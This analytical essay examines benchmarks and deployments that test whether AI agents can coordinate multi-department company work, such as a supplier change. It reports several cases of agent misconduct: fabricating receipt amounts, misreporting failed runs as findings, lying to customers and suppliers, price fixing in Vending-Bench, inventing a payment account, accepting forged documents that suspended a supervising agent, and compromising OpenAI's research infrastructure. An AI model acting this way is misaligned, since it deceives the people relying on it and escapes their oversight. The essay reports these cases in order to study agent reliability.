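Experiments on teams of agents usually isolate one weakness, but a company needs the whole job done correctly. *Organizing Intelligence*, a primer that Google DeepMind published in May 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026), gives an example of such a job. It shares its title with the paper by Imas and colleagues. In the example, an executive tells an AI system to diversify the company's sources of raw materials so that its carbon footprint falls by 25 percent and its costs don't rise. According to Gonzalez, no agent available in early 2026 could fully carry out that instruction. Gonzalez expected that highly capable agents would soon manage such jobs, working for days or weeks before they reported back to a person.

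### What a change of suppliers involves

Gonzalez writes that a group of agents would have to research the world market, request bids through the suppliers' software, and negotiate contracts while weighing sustainability against price. Most of that work is with outsiders, but the manufacturer of the heating controller would have at least as much to coordinate inside the company. Suppose it buys three materials, and its purchasing agent proposes two changes.

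| Material | Emissions now (tonnes of CO₂ a year) | Proposed change | Effect on emissions | Effect on yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 480 | A smelter that runs on hydropower | −280 | +€12,000 |
| Plastic | 300 | A cheaper supplier further away | +20 | −€15,000 |
| Copper | 80 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 860 | | −260 (−30%) | −€3,000 |

The job is done in the purchasing agent's spreadsheet, but engineering still has to find out whether the new plastic survives the heat near a boiler. If the tests and a new safety certificate cost €10,000, the first year would cost €7,000 more, and finance has to decide whether a one-off cost breaks the rule about costs. Legal may discover that the aluminium contract runs for another year. The instruction also leaves unclear whether the 30 percent cut applies to emissions from materials or to the whole company's emissions. If materials cause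 only half of the company's emissions, cutting theirs by 30 percent reduces the total by 15 percent.

The whole job therefore has about seven steps:

1. Find out what the executive means by "footprint" and "costs".
2. Collect the company's own data on what it buys, from whom and on what terms.
3. Find suppliers and get bids.
4. Negotiate.
5. Reconcile the plan with what engineering, production, legal and finance need.
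6. Get approval from people who may commit the company.
7. Make the change over several months, deal with surprises, and check that emissions fell.

A test of agents can be hard and realistic and still cover only one or two of these steps.

### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects took people more than 6,000 hours, so the average project took about 25 hours and was worth $600. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's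 work is at least as good.

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best agent automated 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 set the new record, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. Some of the rise came from better agent scaffolding, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer models ran with stronger scaffolding.

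The 16 percent success rate is a poor guide to the rate a year from now, because the odds of success rose about 7.5-fold in those nine months. Another rise of that size would bring the rate to 59 percent by April 2027. Two results are too few to establish a trend, especially when the software changed between them. But the increase is a reason to reconsider Suleyman's task forecast for anyone who dismissed it because of the 2.5 percent rate.

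The index's projects are self-contained, which is a more lasting limitation when using it to judge the coordination forecast. A freelancer receives a brief, does the work and hands over the files. Somebody else decides beforehand what the client wants and afterwards fits the result in with everything else. In the change of suppliers, such a project might be a report comparing six aluminium smelters, which is part of the third step. An agent could write every such report perfectly without bringing the company any closer to agreement about the plastic. In February 2026, Epoch AI likewise judged the tasks in economic benchmarks in general "too self-contained to indicate full automation".

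APEX-Agents comes somewhat closer to office work. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI, built it from tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The tasks take several hours and require moving between applications. An agent might have to find a figure in one file, check it against an email and put it into a presentation. The test covers the second step fairly well, at least when the files are tidy and all in one place.

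Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent, Opus 5.5 at 73.5 percent and Fable 5.1 at 68.6 percent. The margins of error are nearly 5 points either way, so the first two are effectively tied. When Mercor introduced the test in January 2026, the best model scored 24 percent. Mercor has since revised the test, so that score is hard to compare exactly with the current ones, but scores have clearly risen.

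Some economists doubt that such progress will ever automate office jobs. Andrey Fradkin described what he called the meeting problem on Justified Posteriors, a podcast he co-hosts about the economics of AI. He argued that agents may learn to produce every report and presentation without taking over the core of many jobs, because much knowledge work is social coordination.

He is right that a benchmark of finished documents can't detect this problem. In an organization of agents, a message can replace the meeting if engineering and purchasing meet only to tell each other about the plastic. But if they meet because purchasing wants the saving and engineering would have to pay for the test, the problem would remain, because a message wouldn't resolve that conflict.

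### The work of Epoch AI's own staff

Epoch AI tested whether models could do the jobs of its own employees. In the first full round, published in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each had one attempt and no human help. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standards it applies to its staff.

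The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that this is a failing mark, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round of tests with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, a lower standard of work that companies still often pay for.

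A model can satisfy 82 percent of the requirements and never finish a job because the chances multiply, as they do for the 30 handoffs in a launch. If a piece of work has ten requirements and the model meets each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others, about one piece in seven would be acceptable. At 65 percent, about one in 75 would be. Real requirements are not independent, and the model tends to fail the hard ones every time, which lowers the figure further. The same arithmetic explains how a model can go quite suddenly from mostly failing at a job to mostly succeeding. At 97 percent per requirement, nearly three pieces in four would be acceptable. Epoch has already seen this happen with simple charts. It dropped that task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates the step in its daily work.

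In November, the models mainly made mistakes of judgment. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for reviewing work and especially for managing it.

A mistake from the October round shows how such a failure could spread through an organization. GPT-6 Astra designed a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A purchasing agent might similarly send a fifth of its requests for bids to the wrong addresses, then report that those smelters were not interested in low-carbon aluminium. Every later step would then rely on a false claim about suppliers.

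Epoch's tasks test the first step better than most benchmarks, because a model asked to write a short research report gets no full specification and has to work out what Epoch would consider good. They barely test the later steps, since no colleague has a conflicting interest and no agent has to get another department to agree to anything. Epoch is also a small research group with unusually high standards and mostly digital work, so a model that fails there might still do well enough for an ordinary firm.

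### How agents' ways of working differ from people's

Finished work shows whether an agent succeeded but not how it did the task, which matters when people and agents pass work back and forth. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford recorded 48 professionals and four agent systems doing the same 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. They turned the recorded clicks, keystrokes and screenshots into sequences of steps that they could compare.

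Agents and people went through broadly similar steps in a similar order. But the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even designing a logo or laying out slides, while people used visual software that let them see their work as they did it. The agents took 88 percent less time and cost 90 to 96 percent less than the people. Their work was worse, and they sometimes concealed what they had failed to do. For example, when an agent could not read the amounts on scanned receipts, it entered made-up but plausible amounts in the spreadsheet.

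Agents seldom check one another's claims, so a made-up emissions figure for a smelter could pass from the bid comparison into the contract and the annual report.

The same study found that professionals who used AI for particular steps worked about 24 percent faster, while those who handed it the whole process worked about 18 percent slower, largely because they had to check and repair the result. The systems in the study date from 2025, and one ran on GPT-4o, so the size of these effects has surely changed. Suleyman's forecast relies on people handing over whole processes, so it matters whether doing that is now faster than using AI for particular steps.

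### Simulated companies

Researchers led by Carnegie Mellon University published TheAgentCompany in December 2024. It was the first well-known attempt to put an agent inside a firm. The benchmark simulates a small software company with a file store, code repository, project planner and chat service. The agent gets 175 tasks from engineering, project management, personnel, finance and administration. It can write to colleagues, played by another AI model, and in many tasks it has to, because a colleague has information that isn't in any file.

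Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. The score for a task is

½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

so an agent that earns eight of ten points gets only 0.4. This rewards partial progress but makes the last step worth more than all the earlier ones, as it often is in a company.

At first, the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and completed 24 percent of the tasks. One running on Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed 30 percent. Both did better at programming than at finance or administration, although most people would find the programming harder. Some of the failures were social. When a colleague told an agent whom to ask next, the agent would thank the colleague and treat the task as finished. Another agent couldn't find the right person in the chat service, so it renamed another user to match.

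These models are about two years out of date, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. The test design is still useful, because asking a colleague for missing information is part of the second step, and recognizing that the colleague is the wrong person to ask matters for the sixth. But the simulated colleagues had no work of their own to protect. An agent that does well with a simulated finance director who answers every question helpfully may still struggle with a real one who doesn't want to pay for a safety test.

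ORGWorld, a benchmark from the end of 2026, tests agents in simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organization's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the 18 models tested, completing 69.6 percent of the workdays, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4 percent, and 13 models completed less than 20 percent.

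Those percentages match 39 and 31 successes out of 56, a small enough sample that luck could explain part of the difference between the two leaders. The gap between them and most of the other models is too large to be explained by luck. It suggests that some recent models can follow rules while handling changes during the workday, but many can't.

Of these tests, ORGWorld comes closest to the seventh step, dealing with surprises while a plan is under way, but it does so on a scale of hours, and a change of suppliers takes months. At its ORGWorld success rate, Fable 5.2 would get through a five-day week without a failed day only 16 percent of the time, if the days were independent. This calculation is too pessimistic in that employees also have bad days and repair the damage the next day. It may also be too optimistic, because in a real company the work left unfinished one day adds to the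 problems of the next.

The length of a task alone no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Mantell and Stewart also describe a test on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that requires a long series of connected decisions. Within six months, leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17 percent, against an estimated 85 percent for the best human players. The same model met 65 percent of Epoch's standards in October. A game has fixed rules and a player sees immediately when a card does nothing, but a purchasing agent may not learn for months that it misread a contract clause.

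### Running a small business

Vending-Bench, a test from the start-up Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated business instead of completing a list of tasks. In the original version, published in early 2025, the agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and restock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, against $844 for the one person tested. But the model's results varied widely between runs. In one, it wrongly concluded that the business had closed, noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

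The second version runs for a simulated year and makes suppliers harder to deal with. Some overcharge, some deliver late, and reliable ones can go bankrupt. Agents start with the same $500, and the score is the money in the bank at the end. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly eight times the better result.

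Of these tests, this one most closely matches finding suppliers and negotiating with them. It also shows why a score isn't enough to judge an agent. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds that it never paid and gave suppliers false information to get better prices. In a version where several agents competed, it organized price fixing. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, and it may have recognized that it was in a simulation, so the test doesn't reliably show how it would behave in a real shop. But an executive who asks for 25 percent less carbon at no extra cost is also setting a target and leaving the method open. An agent could meet that target by accepting a certificate that it has reason to doubt.

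Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real goods in Project Vend. In spring 2025, an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes below cost, and gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

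A second phase used newer models and better tools, and added branches in other cities. Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve unusual deals. The hierarchy had only one manager and one subordinate, but it tested whether an agent can coordinate another by exercising authority.

The shop did much better, and weeks with a loss became rare. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after the manager, Seymour Cash, arrived. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop more than discounts would have. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its manager. Both agents were versions of Claude with the same tendency to please, so putting one in charge did not add a different judgment.

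Other changes helped more. Anthropic made Claudius follow a procedure and look up prices and delivery times before it promised anything. A second specialist, which designed and sold merchandise, also did well, probably because its job was easy to separate from the rest of the work. Both results fit the experiments on teams of agents, in which fixed software checks often worked when adding a reviewer did not.

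The sixth step, approval, went badly when *The Wall Street Journal* tested the system in its newsroom at the end of 2025. Journalists persuaded Claudius to give things away. When Seymour Cash tried to stop it, one of them produced forged documents from a supposed board of directors that suspended the manager's powers, and the two agents accepted them after a discussion. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. People at an ordinary supplier have less time and less reason to try such tricks, though a few thousand euros would be a stronger motive than a free snack. The newsroom shop also had only one budget and a few dozen products, so a person could easily see that something had gone wrong.

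### Why a test of a large organization is hard to build

None of these tests puts agents in charge of work that spans the departments of a large organization. Suleyman's forecast is about the fifth step, in which engineering, finance and purchasing have to accept one plan, and the tests almost entirely leave that step out. The studies of shared calendars and budgets by Paliskara and colleagues include real conflicts of interest, but among at most sixteen agents and over one kind of resource.

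Realistic tests are hard to build partly because they would need several years of a company's databases, contracts and emails, with the contradictions left in. Firms won't publish those records, and invented ones tend to be too clean. Even when test designers add contradictions, they can't reproduce a real company's worst ones, which nobody has noticed.

Colleagues are also hard to simulate. If an AI model plays the finance director, the test measures how well agents persuade that model rather than a person. Human actors would be more convincing, but they would have to learn about the company and stay in their roles for weeks.

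Grading also gets harder. An evaluator can grade a freelance project by comparing two files, though even that comparison is uncertain. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, human experts agreed only 70 percent of the time on which of two pieces of work was better, according to *Justified Posteriors*. A change of suppliers has no reference answer. One firm might sensibly pay for the safety test, and another might keep the old plastic and look for savings in freight. Either firm would learn only a year later whether emissions fell and the controllers still work.

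Then there is the number of trials. Suppose one system of agents succeeds at such jobs 70 percent of the time and another 80 percent. To have a good chance (80 percent) of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, a researcher needs about

7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

runs of each. Cursor's most expensive attempt to rebuild SQLite cost over $10,000, and 290 runs at that price would cost about $3 million per system. A comparison with human managers, which is what the third of the four criteria for Suleyman's forecast asks for, would also need 290 changes of supplier by people. A large manufacturer might make a handful in a year.

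AI laboratories would want to train their models in a simulated company that solved all these problems, and it would then stop being a good test. Hong and colleagues mention such training as one reason why benchmark scores outpace useful work, and they compare it to teaching a pupil for an exam. The training might still produce agents that coordinate well, but a hospital or an insurer could no longer tell from their scores what to expect.

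Studying real organizations avoids the need for invented data and actors. A company with 40 similar plants could give agents control of purchasing in 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare costs, errors and the time managers spend across the two groups. This would measure the fifth step under real conditions, among people who have budgets to defend. It would not settle whether agents can run the head office, because a company has only one and so has no comparison group.

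Google DeepMind launched a research competition with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in late 2025, drawing proposals from more than 150 universities. It plans to let some of the chosen teams do fieldwork and collect data inside its own organization, which outsiders rarely get to do. But success at an AI company would not meet the fourth criterion for Suleyman's forecast, which requires success at ordinary large organizations.

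## What organizations were doing with agents by late 2026

Companies gave agents real work before anyone had good tests of how agents coordinate. AI laboratories use agents most heavily and publish figures on how much work agents do. Those figures measure different things, and none measures coordination directly.

### Code and research at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarized the filing in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

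The first figure depends on what Anthropic counts as code. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote over 80 percent of its production code, the code that runs in its products and systems. The company's leaders estimated the share at over 90 percent including scripts, the small programs that engineers write for a single job.

The 45-fold increase is a poor measure of achievement, because agents can write a lot of unnecessary code. Cursor's older system, for example, wrote more than six times as much code as its newer one to rebuild SQLite. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do. Anthropic studied customers who use Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that "people decide what to build, and the agent decides how to build it."

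Anthropic's estimate for research and development is more informative because it covers whole tasks. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led an estimated 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the estimate weights tasks by human working time. If a team's week consists of ten one-hour repairs led by Claude and one 40-hour study design led by a person, Claude leads ten of the eleven tasks but only 20 percent of the work.

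Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the index. That is a reason for caution, since Epoch AI found in November that models ranked their own output above better work by people.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a fault in a pipeline (a chain of programs that process data), repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This is close to what Suleyman described, with an agent doing the work and a person approving it. But the engineer had something definite to approve, because a pipeline either runs or it doesn't. Approving a plan is harder when several departments object to it for different reasons.

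Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that laboratories report how well people oversee their agents and how they allocate their computing power. Both measures would help in judging Suleyman's forecast. For example, an organization may give agents a quarter of its work and then spend much of the savings on overseeing them.

### Whether Anthropic as a whole became faster

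METR tried to measure the effect on Anthropic as a whole. From August to October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's employee surveys and its data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but the study had no control group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October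 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Daily code per engineer rose more than 45-fold, but the company's models improved only about twice as fast as before. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. These numbers cover different periods and measure different things, so their ratios would be meaningless. But they fit the complaint of Mollick's executives that very productive small teams don't automatically make a very productive company.

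### What OpenAI's agents finished and what its people decided

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

To measure success, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine its researchers' sessions with agents. The classifier estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and judged whether the agent succeeded. The published success rates exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome. If an agent succeeds at 40 of 100 tasks, fails at 40, and the outcomes of the other 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 60 percent.

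OpenAI's follow-up report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The press repeated that figure, which was up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13 to 35 percent.

These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and people learn which tasks to delegate. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. A team that delegated equal numbers of each would have an overall success rate of 52 percent. If it switched to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 65.5 percent without any improvement in the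 agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, which may explain part of the increase from 23 to 46 percent.

In the six months before the September report, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI writes that its staff still choose what to research and which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, stop or release a system. It also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a tiny part of that output. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, which understates planning because a decision to stop a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

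Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's agent, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage over agents in coming up with ideas.

The September report also contains a small piece of direct evidence about coordination. OpenAI's researchers used to post technical questions to other teams on an internal channel, and some teams held office hours to help with failing experiments. During 2026, posts on the channel and attendance at office hours declined, and one team stopped holding them. Colleagues said agents had become very good at troubleshooting the research infrastructure. Researchers can now often get answers from an agent instead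 of another team, which removes some of the relaying between people that Suleyman predicts will disappear. However, these questions have right answers, and the other team benefits from not having to answer them.

By OpenAI's account, its staff dealt with the harder conflicts, which involved weighing safety against speed and finding other uses for very expensive computing. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, early evidence that Astra might be dangerous in cyberattacks led to stricter rules on where researchers could run it. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59 percent, and other models absorbed about 85 percent of the freed computing.

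More output from agents also means more to check. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others that day. The Rundown AI suggests that faster AI research could similarly leave more results to replicate and review.

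### Lawyers and recruiters with agents

OpenAI's use of agents extends well beyond research, so it is a slightly better model of an ordinary company. Nearly 98 percent of its employees used Codex by June 2026, up from about 40 percent in August 2025. Use among non-developers grew 137-fold. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* objects that every number comes from the company that sells the product. The study also had co-authors at Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), but it relied on OpenAI's data.

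OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the legal, finance and recruiting departments began using Codex for most of their AI work around April 2026. They switched later than the technical teams, but faster. The average lawyer or recruiter now generates over 85 percent of their output tokens on Codex and the rest on ChatGPT. Among active users, median use in June was 56 times its level of the previous November in the research department and 13 times in the legal department.

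Token counts exaggerate the shift to agents because an agent generates far more tokens per request than a chatbot. If an agent generates 50 times as many, a lawyer who gives an agent one request in ten will generate about 85 percent of their tokens with it. The figures also don't show whether the legal department's agents pass anything to finance's. Even if every department had switched to agents, employees could still be emailing the results to other departments.

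### Ordinary companies

Official statistics still mostly measure whether a business uses AI at all, so they count a firm that uses it to translate its website the same as one that has agents in every department. In autumn 2025, about 10 percent of businesses in the US Census Bureau's regular survey, which has a sample of 1.2 million, said they used AI to produce goods or services. When the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, the share rose to 17 or 18 percent. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, and 55 percent of those with at least 250.

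In the summer of 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,993 people in 105 countries about their organizations' use of agents. Twenty-three percent said their organization was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said it was experimenting. No more than 10 percent reported expanding use in any single function, such as finance or marketing, and most organizations that were expanding did so in only one or two functions. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, its respondents are not a random sample of companies, and agents have improved a lot since. But the survey shows how a majority of organizations can be trying agents while very few use them across departments.

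None of these figures shows how many companies have agents that hand work from one department to another, the number that matters most for Suleyman's forecast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that the data needed to track AI's effects is struggling to keep up with the technology.

The more recent evidence comes from companies that sell agents. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports the share of weekly users who have plugins, which connect an agent to a company's data and tools. With a sales plugin, an agent might read the customer database and earlier proposals, then draft a reply for an employee to review. The share was 9 percent at typical business customers, 21 percent at a more advanced group that OpenAI calls "frontier firms", and 95 percent at OpenAI itself. An agent without such a connection can't look up a changed delivery date,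 so plugins are almost a precondition for coordinating anything. OpenAI has an interest in telling customers that they are behind, but these figures are easier to believe because they make its own product look little used.

Spending shows a similar gap. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that users of Anthropic's enterprise product who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $50,000 in a month of 21 working days. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an average of what customers pay and the second is a median at prices OpenAI doesn't pay itself. But a gap of several hundred times is too large to come from that difference, so office workers at ordinary companies were using AI far less intensively than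 people at the laboratories.

### Three deployments

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that gave AI a large job and then partly reversed course. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and solved customers' problems in under two minutes instead of 11. Customers could still ask for a person.

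In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again but kept its assistant, which took on more work than before. By Klarna's count, the assistant was doing the work of 853 people later that year. Klarna's first figures had measured speed and volume, which were easy to count, and the loss of quality took more than a year to affect its policy.

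In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. In August, the bank apologized and reversed the cuts, admitting that it had not properly considered all the relevant factors. The bot may have worked quite well, but management made a mistake in matching the number of staff to the bot's capacity and the number of calls.

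IBM's AskHR works inside the company, so it is closer to coordination. It answers employees' questions about leave, pay and similar matters, and carries out more than 80 kinds of personnel task. IBM says it resolves 94 percent of common questions and passes the rest to human advisers. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI had replaced the work of a few hundred people in human resources, while the company hired more programmers and salespeople. IBM sells similar systems, so it has an interest in reporting good results. The 94 percent also covers only routine questions, and the hardest cases probably account for much more than 6 percent of the advisers' former workload.

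Each of the three systems works within a single function, where many similar requests arrive every day. People decided how much work to give each system and what to do about the staff. A system that spanned departments would also have detected that Commonwealth Bank's call centre was paying overtime while another part of the bank was preparing to cut jobs there.

### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

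In June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It thought many projects were early experiments driven by hype. It also accused vendors of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and older automation as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did.

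In December 2026, the forecast still had about a year to run. If companies cancelled projects at a constant rate and 40 percent were gone after 30 months, the share cancelled after 18 months would be

1 − 0.6^(18/30) ≈ 26%

so about a quarter of the projects that existed in June 2025 should have ended by now. Checking this would require a list of those projects, and Gartner didn't publish one. Companies rarely announce that they have cancelled something, and they can fold a failed pilot into a new project with another name. New projects also keep starting, which lowers the share of cancellations among all projects to date. Klarna's change of course would probably not count, since the assistant stayed in use.

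Anthropic's filing lists 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000, which is indirect evidence against a general retreat from AI. But LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) counts the volatility of Anthropic's large customers among the risks to the company, and the total would not reveal many small cancellations offset by a few large successes.

Even if Gartner is right, the failures would be weak evidence about whether agents will coordinate the work of large organizations by 2029. Companies abandon many software projects, and a project that was too expensive with 2025 models may pay for itself with cheaper ones. Gartner, which advises large organizations on technology, also expected agents to make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. That is a far weaker prediction than Suleyman's.

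### Why organizations may set the pace

The gap between the laboratories and everyone else could close quickly if it exists only because most companies are slow to buy new software. But it may last if, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than the technology's capabilities will. They argue this even though they consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast.

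Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects on society. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously and assume that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and want technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues think both the potential and the obstacles deserve attention. For example, if AI discovers drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years. Many sceptics only point out such obstacles, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

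The heating controller's manufacturer faces the same problem when it changes a supplier. If the change takes 100 working days, people might spend 30 of them on research, bids and drafting, and the other 70 waiting for a laboratory slot, a safety certificate, a budget meeting and someone to return from holiday.

| | Days of work | Days of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 30 | 70 | 100 |
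| Agents do the work ten times faster | 3 | 70 | 73 |
| No agents, but the company halves the waiting | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Both | 3 | 35 | 38 |

If a share w of the time is waiting and agents do the rest s times faster, the new time as a share of the old is

w + (1 − w)/s

As s grows, this approaches w. However fast the agents were, changing supplier would still take at least 70 days unless the company also changed how it tests, approves and budgets. In this example, halving the waiting saves more time than making the work ten times faster.

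Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed society but remained "normal". The economist Paul David showed that American factories took about four decades after the first power stations of the 1880s to gain much from electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout, in which a central shaft drove every machine. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory around the flow of work. A company that gives every employee an agent but keeps its old departments, forms and meetings is at the same stage as a factory that had replaced its steam engine but not changed its layout.

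Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first evaluations of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that agents wrote. This is evidence about what agents can do, not about how fast organizations change. If weakness on open-ended work is the real obstacle, a better model could remove it within months, and the argument about organizations would need its own evidence.

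OpenAI's experience is also evidence against very slow adoption. Its share of employees using Codex rose from about 40 to 98 percent in less than a year, and its lawyers changed their habits faster than its engineers had. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But both companies hire people who want to use AI, have their own engineers to fix it, and can change their procedures without asking a regulator, so they show how fast an organization can change when it faces almost no obstacles. A hospital would need new rules on who may approve a treatment, agreement from its insurers, and connections to its old databases before its agents could do comparable work.

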